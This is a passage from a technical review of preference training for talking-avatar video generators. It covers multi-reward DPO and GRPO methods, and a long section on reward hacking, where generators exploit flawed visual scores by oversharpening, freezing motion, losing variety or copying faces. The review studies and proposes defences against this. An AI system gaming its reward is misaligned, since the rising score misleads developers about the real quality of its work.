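Ordinary DPO produced 78% of the split method's gain in hand-keypoint confidence but only 9% of its gain in hand movement. Liang and colleagues attribute this difference to fidelity being easier to learn. But the paper describes the ordinary DPO data in two ways. According to one passage, winners were better on both criteria, which would support their explanation. According to another, the team averaged the two scores, so conflicting labels could also be responsible.

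Separate labels seem to matter more for movement than the split between early and late steps. Without the split, training still produced 73% of the gain in hand movement. The split added the rest and also improved FVD and hand-keypoint confidence.

The switch point has to be fairly precise. At $0.1T$, hand-motion variance reached only 42.0. At $0.4T$, it reached 48.3, but hand-keypoint confidence fell to 0.852, below the starting model's. The best overall results came at $0.2T$, though they may be slightly optimistic because the team compared switch points on the same test it used for the final results.

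Larger movements aren't necessarily more natural. An avatar that waved its arms at inappropriate moments would still score well on hand-motion variance. *Live Avatar* (2025) reports that OmniAvatar, another audio-driven system, had strong automatic scores but exaggerated its movements, and human evaluators gave it lower ratings for naturalness. Liang and colleagues trained on human rankings but didn't ask people to judge the result. Their measurements show that the hands move more and look better formed. The lower FVD suggests that the videos also became more like real ones, but this is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

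### FantasyTalking2: a critic and three adapters

In August 2025, a team at Alibaba published *FantasyTalking2*, which separates motion naturalness, lip synchronisation and visual quality. The team trained a reward model called Talking-Critic to label pairs of videos, so people didn't have to label every pair. Talking-Critic builds on Qwen2.5-Omni, which processes video and sound together, so unlike VideoReward it can score lip synchronisation.

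Its training data consisted of about 4,000 real clips and 6,000 clips generated by four avatar systems. Three annotators answered a yes/no question about each criterion for every clip, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The table shows how often different methods matched human labels on another 1,000 clips. The fixed measures were the amount of movement for motion, Sync-C for lips and Q-Align for visual quality, each with the threshold that gave it the highest accuracy.

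| Judge | Motion | Lips | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni before training | 63.15% | 52.63% | 61.24% |
| Fixed measure | 78.42% | 72.34% | 68.85% |
| Talking-Critic | 92.50% | 86.94% | 94.67% |

Lips were the hardest to judge. The team collected the test clips the same way as the training clips, so many of the test clips were probably real recordings. The critic may be less accurate when it compares generated videos with each other.

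For each new set of inputs, the same four systems made four videos each, and the critic scored them. These scores produced 410,000 preference pairs: 180,000 for motion, 100,000 for lips and 130,000 for visual quality. The same video could be preferred on one criterion and rejected on another.

A separate LoRA adapter was trained on each set with DPO. For the lip adapter, a mask restricts the loss to the mouth region, so pairs labelled for their lips don't train the generator on differences in hair or background. The mask also excludes the cheeks and much of the jaw, which move during speech.

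The three adapters work at the same time, so their changes can conflict. A small network called a gate therefore sets their weights for each layer $l$ of the transformer:

$$w^l = \mathrm{softmax}(W^l\, t_{\mathrm{emb}}) + b^l, \qquad h' = h + \sum_{i=1}^{3} w^l_i\, \Delta h_i$$

Here $t_{\mathrm{emb}}$ encodes the denoising step, $h$ is the layer's original output and $\Delta h_i$ is the change that adapter $i$ would make to it. Training determines $W^l$ and $b^l$. For instance, the layer might multiply the motion adapter's change by 0.6, the lip adapter's by 0.1 and the visual quality adapter's by 0.3, then add all three to $h$. The weights can vary gradually from step to step, whereas AlignHuman switches at a fixed point.

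The team trained the gate on another 18,000 pairs with the adapters frozen. In each pair, the winner was a real recording and the loser was a generated version of it, because the team assumed the recording was better on all three criteria.

| Training | Hand-motion variance | Sync-C | Q-Align | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.1 | 3.154 | 3.685 | 483.1 |
| Ordinary DPO | 36.5 | 4.381 | 3.970 | 350.1 |
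| One weight per adapter | 37.2 | 5.565 | 4.029 | 353.2 |
| Weights by layer only | 38.2 | 5.509 | 3.994 | 358.0 |
| Weights by step and layer | 41.9 | 5.704 | 4.071 | 341.2 |

The paper calls ordinary DPO's effect on movement and lips negligible, but ordinary DPO produced about half of the full method's gain in both hand movement and Sync-C. It trained only on pairs in which one video won on all three criteria, while the adapters had more than twenty times as many pairs. If ordinary DPO's pairs were the gate's real-versus-generated pairs, as the paper suggests, they were also difficult to learn from, since using real recordings as winners made TAVR worse. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the criteria.

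Giving each adapter a single weight, the simplest way of combining them, produced 95% of the gain in Sync-C but only 60% of the gain in hand movement. Varying the weights by step and layer therefore mattered mainly for movement.

In a user study, 24 participants rated videos from 0 to 10:

| System | Visual quality | Lips | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FantasyTalking2 | 8.42 | 7.96 | 8.14 |
| MultiTalk | 7.40 | 7.14 | 6.81 |
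| OmniAvatar | 8.09 | 7.06 | 5.95 |
| HunyuanAvatar | 6.25 | 6.29 | 6.78 |
| FantasyTalking (starting model) | 6.71 | 6.81 | 5.82 |

This user study included the starting model, unlike Hallo4's, so it gives direct evidence that preference training helped. Average ratings rose on all three criteria, and FantasyTalking2 beats every other system in the table. Lip ratings improved least, by 1.15 points, even though Sync-C rose by 81%. The paper reports a 15.0% advantage over MultiTalk for motion and 12.7% for lips, but the ratings in the table give about 20% and 11%.

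### Do automatic labels multiply the critic's errors?

The two projects needed different kinds of human work:

| | Liang and colleagues | *FantasyTalking2* |
|---|---|---|
| Clips judged by people | 40,000 | about 10,000, plus 1,000 for testing |
| Task | Rank four videos on two criteria | Answer three yes/no questions per clip |
| Pairs for separate criteria | up to 120,000 | 410,000 |
| Labelling videos from a new generator | More human rankings | Run the critic again |

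FantasyTalking2 used judgements on a quarter as many clips, but three people judged each one, for about 90,000 answers in total. People judged the clips one at a time, so the critic has to infer which of two acceptable videos is better.

A pair combines two of the critic's judgements, so it can be wrong more often than a single judgement. Suppose the critic pairs a clip it considers good with one it considers bad, and each judgement about lips has an independent 86.94% chance of being right. Among 100,000 lip pairs, both judgements would be right in about 76,000. One would be wrong in about 23,000, so people would have given both clips the same answer. Both would be wrong in about 1,700, which reverses the label. The actual number of errors could be lower if the team selected only pairs with a large gap in scores.

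Random errors like these tend to cancel out over many pairs, but systematic errors don't. If the critic slightly favoured wide mouth movements, for example, that bias would run throughout the data, and labelling more pairs would only make the generator learn it more reliably. The user study suggests that any such bias didn't outweigh the benefits, but it doesn't compare the critic's labels with an equal number of human labels.

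In *Training-Free Multi-Character Audio-Driven Animation via Diffusion Transformer with Reward Feedback*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose their pairs without annotators, by taking five segments from each training sample and making the one with the highest Sync-C the winner and the one with the lowest the loser. On HDTF, a set of high-resolution talking videos, Sync-C rose from 7.89 to 8.15. FID and FVD also improved, so selecting for lip accuracy didn't harm these automatic measures of picture quality. But this stage also included 100,000 further steps with the ordinary training loss, which may account for some of the improvement.

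### Several rewards in one group

GRPO has the same problem with combined scores, because it gives each video in a group a single advantage. *GDPO* (2026) describes how adding the rewards before normalising them loses information. Suppose one of two videos scores 0 for both lips and movement, and the other scores 1 for lips and 0 for movement. Their totals, 0 and 1, become advantages of −1 and 1. If the second video instead scores 1 for both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and 1, so the video gets no more credit for improving both criteria than for improving one.

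GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, much as DanceGRPO does. The advantages are then −1 and 1 in the first case and −2 and 2 in the second. GDPO also normalises the advantages across the whole batch to keep their scale stable. Normalising each reward separately makes the rewards comparable, but a large gain in lip accuracy can still outweigh a loss in natural movement.

*GDPO-Listener* (Jin, Siniukov and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to avatars that listen as well as speak. It rewards expression, jaw, neck, eyelids, eye direction and head rotation separately, so that parameters with large numerical ranges don't dominate the others. The rewards encourage varied movement because ordinary training tends to produce nearly motionless listeners. As with hand movement in AlignHuman, more movement is an improvement only if it suits the conversation.

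For systems that generate sound and video together, *AV-GRPO* (2026) holds one fixed and compares different versions of the other. When the audio is fixed, all videos in a group have the same speech, so none scores better on synchronisation just because its speech was easier to match. Talking avatars already have this advantage when every video in a group uses the same driving audio.

VibeAvatar, published in September 2026, trains lip movement and overall movement in separate stages. Wang and colleagues first train a module that turns speech features into signals for mouth movement, then freeze it. They then apply GRPO to only the early denoising steps, to improve head movement and expressiveness without disturbing the lips. The reward is a fixed weighted sum of an image-preference score and VideoReward's scores for visual and motion quality, so it doesn't directly measure lip synchronisation.

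Lip sync didn't get worse after GRPO. Sync-D, for which lower is better, fell from 6.948 to 6.910 on HDTF and from 7.608 to 7.439 on RAVDESS, a set of emotional speech and song. However, the ablations don't include GRPO on all denoising steps, so they don't establish that limiting it to the early steps protected lip sync.

Wang and colleagues also describe a clear trade-off between lip synchronisation and attractiveness in earlier systems, but their own results don't show it consistently. Of the five competitors they tested, Wan-S2V scored highest on both Sync-C and attractiveness on both datasets. A better generator can improve on several criteria at once, even if preference training sometimes has to trade one for another.

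## How reward hacking appears in visual judgements

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, speak of reward hacking when a model exploits weaknesses in an imperfect score and does worse at the true goal. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between goal and score the proxy gap. For a video $x_0$ made from inputs $c$, it is:

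$$\Delta(x_0, c) = r^*(x_0, c) - \tilde r(x_0, c)$$

Here $r^*$ is what the video is worth to the people who want it, which nobody can observe directly, and $\tilde r$ is the training score. Suppose that before training, a generator's typical video is worth 3 out of 5 and scores 3. After training, it is worth 2.5 but scores 4.5. The gap $r^* - \tilde r$ has gone from 0 to −2, and a developer who looks only at the score would report a large improvement.

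### Three problems that look similar

Training for lip accuracy may make an avatar's head stiffer. This is a trade-off if viewers agree that the lips match the speech better, because the higher lip score reflects a real improvement. It would be reward hacking if the lip score rose but viewers found the lips no better.

An overfitted generator does well on the faces and voices in its training data and badly on new ones. Reward hacking usually carries over to new inputs because the flaw is in the reward score, not the training examples. Testing on new faces therefore exposes overfitting but can miss reward hacking.

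Annotators can also prefer qualities that don't serve the avatar's purpose. If they like smooth skin, a reward model that scores smooth skin highly predicts their choices correctly, even though the video looks less like a recording.

| | Score on new inputs | Viewers' rating of the same property |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Rises | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Stays level or falls |
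| Honest trade-off | Rises | Rises, while another property gets worse |
| Overfitting | Stays level or falls | Stays level or falls |
| Unwise preference | Rises | Rises |

The last row looks the same as real improvement, so ratings alone can't separate the two.

### Why visual scores are exposed

The usual explanation for reward hacking in visual judgements has four parts. Developers train visual scores on limited data and have no right answer to check the scores against. Many scores cover only a few frames at low resolution. Finally, training the generator to raise a score pushes it towards videos unlike any in the score's own training data.

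The data are limited, but coverage seems to matter more than size. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) had 72,000 human-labelled pairs for its ranking models, but still added 10,000 pairs with artificial slow motion so that the models would judge the rhythm and amount of movement as well as single frames. Talking avatars are at least as specialised as anime, where, according to Li and colleagues, general video reward models similarly miss stylisation and character consistency.

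A reward model can also look accurate but guide training poorly. *SoliReward* warns that accuracy on familiar data doesn't predict well how useful a model will be in training, so it tests its models on videos from newer generators. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) study latent reward models, which score latents directly, as DreamVideo-Omni's does. They built four from different layers of the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 generator, then counted how many updates the generator could take before fewer than 30% of its test videos contained clear movement.

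| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Correlation with picture quality | Updates before movement collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 68.2% | 0.41 | 420 |
| 71.6% | 0.37 | 290 |
| 74.1% | 0.43 | 510 |
| 76.4% | 0.54 | 850 |

The model with 71.6% accuracy failed sooner than the one with 68.2%. The correlation with picture quality, which the team measured on generated videos, correctly ranks all four models by how soon they failed. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits SoliReward's warning.

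Reward hacking can occur even when a task has a right answer. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a generator to make videos of an agent finding its way through a maze. When the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL judged the videos, it gave high scores to wrong routes if the movement looked smooth and purposeful. Checking the route with a program made training stable, but the reward needed an extra term because the generator could otherwise score well by removing walls from the maze in later frames. A right answer leaves fewer opportunities for reward hacking, but the check still has to cover everything that matters.

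Sparse sampling misses some brief faults. VideoReward samples two frames per second, as do HeyGen's measures of face similarity and picture quality. Because the samples are half a second apart, a fault that lasts a fifth of a second falls between them 60% of the time. But scores can also fail when no frames are skipped. The image scores that Hong and colleagues tested missed obvious faults in single pictures, and Su and colleagues' reward models work on the whole compressed video.

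The best evidence of reward hacking comes from videos that a reward model was not trained on. Su and colleagues trained a generator against a fixed reward model, then compared generated and real videos in the reward model's internal features. The two groups were almost completely separate, with only 1.3% of each video's nearest neighbours coming from the other group. Generated videos were in a region of uniformly high scores, beyond the range that real ones covered. But the reward model had wrongly scored generated videos higher from the outset, averaging 0.666 against 0.551 for real ones. A thousand updates roughly doubled this gap, from 0.115 to 0.241.

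An inaccurate score doesn't have to make videos worse. Suppose a score equals a video's quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. If training favours high-scoring videos, the part of the gain that is real is, on average:

$$\frac{\text{gain in quality}}{\text{gain in score}} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If errors in the score vary as much as quality, half of the gain in score reflects better quality. Videos from one generator and one set of inputs resemble each other, so their quality may vary only half as much as the errors, which reduces that share to 20%. Quality still rises, but much less than the score. It falls only if features that raise the score tend to lower quality, for example if extra sharpness raises the score but makes skin look artificial.

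### Artefacts that score as detail

The most controlled evidence comes from images, not video. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an image generator available in one- and seven-billion-parameter versions, on the same prompts with different rewards. The rewards were HPS, which predicts human preference; Grounding DINO, which detects whether the requested objects are present; ORM, a fine-tuned model that judges whether the image matches the prompt; and HPS and Grounding DINO together. During training, they also tracked scores that weren't part of the reward.

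The HPS reward led to oversaturated colours, while the detector and ORM rewards led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. Scores related to the reward rose, while others often fell. Under every reward, the images had structural faults such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why training didn't remove these faults, the team collected 202 pairs of images and scored them with existing metrics. Each pair had one clean image and one with artefacts, both for the same prompt.

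| Score | What it should measure | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | Picture quality | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Aesthetic Score | Attractiveness | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| DeQA | Picture quality | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| HPS | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ORM | Agreement with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| Grounding DINO | Requested objects | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| UnifiedReward | Quality and agreement | 86 | 92 | 24 |
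| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 |

The scores failed in two ways. ORM, Grounding DINO and UnifiedReward rarely scored the flawed image higher, but they often gave both images the same score, which gives training no signal to remove the flaw. MANIQA scored the flawed image higher in 60% of pairs, which is worse than chance, perhaps because broken structure adds edges and texture that resemble detail. Training on MANIQA could therefore encourage artefacts.

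The effect on the images was mixed. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rate their realism on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on HPS lowered the larger model's realism from 0.547 to 0.475 while raising attractiveness from 0.553 to 0.653, which looks like reward hacking. For the smaller model, the same reward raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, and the other rewards also raised it by varying amounts, so a flawed reward can evidently still help a weak generator. The team also measured artefacts with their own detector, and none of the rewards improved the result much. This is evidence that training failed to remove artefacts, but it doesn't show that training added them.

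For video, Su and colleagues recorded a much faster failure. When they trained Wan2.1 against a fixed latent reward model without any constraint, the score reached about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15, grid patterns appeared by update 24, and the picture had collapsed by update 100. There is little doubt that this was reward hacking, because the score stayed close to its maximum while the videos were visibly ruined.

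### Over-sharpening

Sharpening makes edges stand out by exaggerating the difference between each pixel and its surroundings. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.60 and the average around it is 0.55, a simple filter might add the difference and set the pixel to 0.65. This increases the contrast but adds no information to the picture. A quality score fitted to human ratings can still rise if sharp pictures in its training data were usually good ones.

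In HeyGen's *Avatar V* evaluation, Google's video generator Veo 3.1 scored 4.95 on the quality metric Q-Align, while real recordings scored 4.75. HeyGen suspects that over-sharpening inflated Veo's score. Its researchers noticed the effect in Veo's videos and write that it can raise quality scores without making the videos look better to people.

HeyGen competes with Veo, and its own human ratings only weakly support its complaint about Veo, since its annotators rated Veo's visual quality almost as high as Avatar V's. Avatar V, Seedance 2.0 and Kling O3 Pro also scored above the recordings on Q-Align, at 4.85, 4.85 and 4.80, and HeyGen doesn't explain why Avatar V did. Avatar V uses a separate network to add detail at high resolution, which can make a video crisper than a recording without any training on human judgements. Nobody outside Google knows whether Veo's training used a score like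 Q-Align.

To test whether the score is at fault, a developer could sharpen real recordings by increasing amounts and compare Q-Align scores with viewers' ratings at each level. If the scores kept rising after the ratings had begun to fall, a generator could raise its score by oversharpening its videos.

### Still video that scores as consistent

Many measures of consistency compare frames with each other, so a video that repeats one frame gets full marks. Su and colleagues saw the generator drift in this direction when they added the ordinary flow-matching loss to the fixed reward. That loss slowed the collapse. Of the 72 videos in their motion test, the number with clear movement fell by more than half:

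| Updates | Reward | Moving videos | Subject consistency | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 49 | 96.35 | 67.91 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 39 | 97.04 | 67.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 20 | 97.59 | 64.23 |

The reward didn't measure consistency directly, but consistency rose because less was moving. A developer who used consistency as an independent check would have been wrongly reassured.

The details of this case are less certain than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, a generator trained for 500 updates against a fixed reward moves almost as much as it did before training, but its picture quality is only 60.01. A plot of training with the flow-matching loss also shows no clear rise in reward over 2,500 updates. Reward hacking may therefore take different forms in different runs, and the added loss may sometimes prevent the reward from having much effect.

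Stillness has causes other than reward hacking. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) found that plain fine-tuning on good videos pushed both of its example clips towards static frames, probably because the training videos contained little motion. Su and colleagues also fine-tune with a flow-matching loss, and they report no run with that loss alone, so it could have caused some of the lost movement.

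The shortcut doesn't work against every reward. *EgoForge* (2026) trains a generator to make first-person videos in which someone carries out a task. Its developers tested their reward on a still video that showed the completed task in every frame. The video scored 0.82 for matching the target image, but only 0.21 for showing the right sequence of causes and effects and 0.30 for a consistent environment. Its overall reward was 0.44, below the median of 0.68 for generated videos. A generator that trains for thousands of steps could still find other shortcuts that the developers didn't think of.

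A completely still talking avatar would score badly on Sync-C, because its lips have to follow the speech. The risk is an avatar whose mouth moves accurately while its head, eyes and shoulders stay still.

### Loss of variety

A generator can also end up producing only a few kinds of video that score well. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe this as a built-in tendency of reward maximisation, which in the extreme puts all the probability on one output. The ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective has the same tendency. If three videos are equally likely before training and have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, training with $\beta = 1$ gives them probabilities of 40%, 36% and 24%. With $\beta = 0.01$, the highest-scoring video gets more than 99.99%, although the second scores nearly as well.

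Even a perfectly accurate score would lead to the same loss of variety, because a score for one video can't measure how much a set of videos varies. This loss counts as reward hacking only if the developer wanted variety and took the rising score as a sign of overall improvement.

In Su and colleagues' slower run, generated videos moved closer together in the reward model's feature space. The distance from each generated video to its ten nearest neighbours started at 1.16 times the corresponding distance for real videos, then fell to 0.76 times after 500 updates and 0.74 after 1,000. Models trained using Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty similarly produced near-identical images. For avatars, the loss of variety might be easy to overlook, since each video could look fine by itself. A customer would notice only after several videos that the avatar ends every sentence with the same nod, and an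 annotator who compares two clips might never notice.

### When avatars score higher than real people

A real person's lips match their speech by definition, so a generated video that gets a better lip-sync score (higher Sync-C or lower Sync-D) than a recording should raise suspicion. This happens in both Hallo4 and Avatar V.

| Test | Sync-C, generated | Sync-C, recordings | Sync-D, generated | Sync-D, recordings |
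|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallo4 on HDTF | 9.161 | 8.976 | 6.987 | 6.359 |
| Hallo4 on Celeb-V | 5.689 | 4.550 | 7.853 | 8.090 |
| Avatar V | 8.97 | 7.93 | 6.75 | 6.76 |

Cui and colleagues write that Hallo4 surpasses real videos on both lip-sync measures on HDTF, but the real videos score better on Sync-D. Both measures come from the same network, SyncNet, so they should agree if Hallo4's lip movements really were more accurate than those in real videos.

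Generated videos can get higher SyncNet scores than real recordings without reward hacking. People in real recordings turn their heads, cover their mouths and speak into poor microphones, and cameras add noise and blur. A generated face is usually clean, well lit and turned towards the camera, which makes its lips easier for SyncNet to match with the sound. Scores also vary widely among real recordings, from 8.976 on HDTF to 4.550 on Celeb-V, whose videos come from much more varied conditions. Real people's lips can't be nearly twice as accurate in one collection as in the other, so much of the difference must come from the recording conditions.

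On Celeb-V, five of Hallo4's seven competitors also scored better than the recordings, including SadTalker, which predates preference training for avatars. None of the seven did so on HDTF, where the recordings are cleaner. Since systems without preference training show the same result, preference training can't be the main reason for it.

Microphone quality is a weaker explanation for the gap in HeyGen's test, because the avatar uses the real clip's audio and poor sound should affect both videos. Turned heads and blurred mouths could still explain the gap.

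HeyGen's human ratings suggest that Sync-C is unreliable in some cases:

| System | Sync-C | Human rating of lip sync |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar V | 8.97 | 4.69 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 8.86 | 4.64 |
| Veo 3.1 | 8.05 | 4.62 |
| OmniHuman 1.5 | 7.53 | 4.04 |
| Kling O3 Pro | 5.16 | 4.40 |

Human ratings and Sync-C put the top three in the same order. But Kling has by far the lowest Sync-C and a clearly better human rating than OmniHuman. Some competitors generate their own audio, which may have affected this comparison. HeyGen doesn't report a human lip-sync rating for the recordings, which would be the most useful figure here.

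A developer could decide between the two explanations by filming people who face the camera in good light, then generating avatars with the same framing and sound. If the avatars still scored higher, recording conditions wouldn't be the reason. Viewers could then choose the version whose lips match the sound better. If they preferred the recordings, Sync-C would have ranked the videos wrongly.

To prove that training exploited the score, the developer would still have to compare the generator before and after training and find that Sync-C had risen while viewers' ratings of the lips had not. Neither project reports doing this. Hallo4's preference training used human ratings rather than Sync-C, which makes direct exploitation less likely. Avatar V has a synchronisation loss, but HeyGen applied it in an earlier stage and doesn't say which network it relies on. If that network resembles SyncNet,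 the loss could explain the high Sync-C without any contribution from human feedback.

### Frozen, frontal and copied faces

A generator can raise its face similarity score by copying the face in the reference image and keeping the same expression, as happened with IPRO without its safeguards. It can also raise the score by keeping the head facing the camera, because a turned head hides some of the features that ArcFace compares.

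As a check, Shen and colleagues report VBench's dynamic degree, the percentage of videos with clear movement, before and after training with all safeguards in place.

| Generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In-house model, 15 billion parameters | 8.93 | 8.31 |
| Wan2.2, 5 billion parameters | 27.79 | 27.26 |
| Wan2.2, larger version | 19.45 | 19.17 |

Dynamic degree decreased slightly in all three, too little to suggest that the videos froze. But it measures movement across the whole frame, so a person who walks across a room with a fixed stare counts as moving. Shen and colleagues also don't report it for the versions with mostly rigid faces, so it's unclear whether it would have revealed the problem. Their evidence on rigidity comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro's yes/no answers. Gemini flagged some videos from the untrained model too, so the increase after training is more informative than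 the percentage itself.

Other identity projects provide only indirect checks. Guo and colleagues report that VideoReward's overall score for TAVR rose slightly after training. That score includes motion quality but doesn't isolate the face. When HeyGen asked people to rate natural motion, Avatar V got 4.48 out of 5, the highest of the five systems, which makes a frozen face unlikely. Avatar V and every competitor also scored below real recordings on face similarity (0.840 for Avatar V, 0.861 for the recordings), so this measure shows no warning sign in HeyGen's test, unlike Sync-C and Q-Align. A more direct check would compare how much head angle and expression vary in the avatar and in real footage of the same person.

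### When the annotator is mistaken

In all the clear cases so far, people could see the fault that the score missed. Faults that people also miss are harder to detect. An annotator watching a short clip in a small window may overlook teeth that change shape, and a generator may then learn to produce the kinds of faults that annotators overlook. For example, it could blur the teeth, keep the hands out of view or barely open the mouth. The reward model would then be correctly predicting labels that are wrong.

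*DenseDPO* found that annotators are biased towards slow motion, but it is hard to tell whether this is a mistake or a preference. They may prefer a stiff, clean video, or they may notice a brief glitch more easily than a lack of movement and would choose the lively clip if asked about movement directly. In either case, the bias can enter a reward model. According to DenseDPO, VisionReward inherits it because human choices determine the weight of each property, whereas VideoReward avoids it by weighting its properties equally. DenseDPO also found that a generator trained on ordinary pairs produced less motion than one trained on pairs with similar motion, so the annotators' bias does reach the generated videos.

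One way to separate the cases is to have annotators watch the same pair again at full size, at reduced speed or for longer, with a question about the suspected fault. If they change their answer, the original label was a mistake. If they keep it, the preference is probably real, and the developer has to decide whether to follow it. If they never liked the high-scoring video, only the score was wrong.

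Human evaluation can't distinguish real improvement from reward hacking when the same people label the training data and judge the result. HeyGen's trained annotators do both for Avatar V. If they consistently missed a fault, the preference pairs wouldn't penalise it and the final ratings wouldn't reveal it.

How much reward hacking matters depends on whether the goal is realism or identity fidelity. A video is realistic enough if nobody can tell it from a recording under normal viewing conditions, even if a frame-by-frame inspection would expose it. Satisfying the annotators isn't enough for identity fidelity, since most of them have never met the person.

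## Ways to limit reward hacking and what they cost

Reward hacking requires a flawed score and enough training for the generator to exploit the flaw. Developers can limit it by improving the score, changing the score during training, or restricting the training. The remedies below all come from work on images or general video, so their value for talking avatars is partly inferred.

### Cleaner labels and flatter scores

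The first step in *SoliReward*, published in December 2025, is to have annotators watch one video at a time and mark it pass or fail on a single property, such as whether a body is deformed. Five annotators who tried both formats agreed on 77% of the pass/fail labels and 55% of the pairwise comparisons. Agreement is harder when a question has more possible answers, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was also higher for pass/fail labels (0.49 against 0.35).

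The reward model then learns to score every passing video above every failing one, even if their prompts differ. Pairing across prompts makes use of prompts with only one video. It hardly affected accuracy on videos from newer generators (79.5%, compared with 79.2% for pairs with the same prompt).

The plain Bradley-Terry loss separates passes from fails but doesn't limit how far apart the passes can be. If the reward model has come to associate smooth skin with quality, it may score one smooth-skinned pass far above the others, and the generator will pursue smooth skin. SoliReward therefore adds pairs of passes as ties:

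$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_j - r_i)$$

This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 1.55 when they differ by 3, so training pulls the passes together. An invented group of four videos shows the effect on GRPO:

| Video | Score without ties | Advantage | Score with ties | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0 | −1.44 | 0 | −1.72 |
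| Pass | 3.0 | −0.02 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| Pass | 3.2 | 0.07 | 3.1 | 0.53 |
| Pass, smooth skin | 6.0 | 1.39 | 3.4 | 0.74 |

When the three passing videos are tied, training reinforces all of them instead of almost only the smooth-skinned one. The benefit shrinks once every video in a group passes, because GRPO magnifies any remaining differences.

The team trained HunyuanVideo with DanceGRPO and several rewards. VBench-2.0's human fidelity score covers anatomy, clothes and identity. The last column shows VideoReward's motion-quality score.

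| Reward used in training | Reward model's accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| VideoReward's motion quality | – | 0.870 | 0.16 |
| SoliReward without ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| SoliReward, ties among passes and among fails | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| SoliReward, ties among passes only | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |

The reward models were almost equally accurate but trained noticeably different generators. Treating two failed videos as tied probably hurt because one deformed hand can be worse than another. The best version scored higher on VideoReward's motion quality than the generator trained on that score. This is encouraging, although the VideoReward run may have been poorly tuned. The paper has no human comparison of the trained generators, and the method required labels for 250,000 training videos.

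Ties also suit only some questions. SoliReward's appendix proposes checking whether two videos that both pass are equally good or have only cleared a threshold. Ties work reasonably well for "The teeth keep their shape", but not for "This looks like her", because one acceptable likeness can be much better than another. Training on such ties would erase the differences that matter for identity fidelity.

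### Larger reward models and the spread of rewards

A larger reward model may have fewer flaws to exploit. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models from ByteDance with 1 to 26 billion parameters. The reward model is asked whether a new output is better than a good one from the starting model, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes".

The team used these rewards to train the video generator Seedance 1.0 through reward gradients. People then compared how well its videos and the starting model's matched the text. The first two rows give the percentage of "better" answers minus the percentage of "worse" answers.

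| Size of reward model | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video | +28 | +32 | +41 | +45 | +49 |
| Image-to-video | +29 | +34 | +37 | +41 | +47 |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar image pairs | 69.1% | 69.6% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 80.9% |

If nobody had answered "same", +28 would mean a 64% win rate and +49 about 75%. This is good evidence that larger reward models improved agreement with the text, but a loss of natural movement could have gone unnoticed. The last step more than tripled the reward model's size for a gain of four to six points, and reward-gradient training has to keep that model in memory. SoliReward's accuracy on videos from newer generators levelled off sooner, rising from 77.7% with 1 billion parameters to 81.4% with 8 billion and 81.7% with 14 billion.

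Wu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the 26-billion-parameter reward model resists reward hacking. As proof, they cite the variance of rewards over windows of 1,000 training iterations, which stayed high with this model but almost disappeared late in training with the small ones.

A narrow spread of rewards can mean that the generator makes only a few kinds of high-scoring video, that all its videos are good, or that the reward is near its ceiling. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" range from −1 to 1 across a set of videos, which gives rewards from 0.27 to 0.73. If training raises all the log-odds by 4, the rewards range from 0.95 to 0.99. The spread of rewards shrinks by a factor of about eleven, although the videos differ as much as before in log-odds.

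A wide spread of rewards is also ambiguous. A generator could exploit a flaw on only half its prompts, or the larger reward model could be noisier. In Su and colleagues' slower fixed-reward run, the spread of generated videos in the reward model's features held steady late in training while movement fell sharply. They measured distances between features, not the variance of rewards, but their result is still a reason not to rely on spread alone. A wide spread shows only that the rewards haven't collapsed to a single value, so the human comparisons are better evidence that RewardDance improved its generator.

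### A second score for artefacts

Hong and colleagues (January 2026) kept the original rewards and added another, ArtifactReward, for faults that those rewards didn't detect. They prompt Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and use the probability of "no" as the score. Without retraining the model, they ran a search procedure that repeatedly rewrote the question based on mistakes on about 200 labelled images and kept the versions that best separated clean images from flawed ones.

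ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the team's 202 test pairs, tied in 2 and was wrong in 39. With ties counted as half correct, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 68% for the best existing score. The table shows ArtifactReward's effect on the seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Realism | Attractiveness | Agreement with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
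| Starting model | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.434 |
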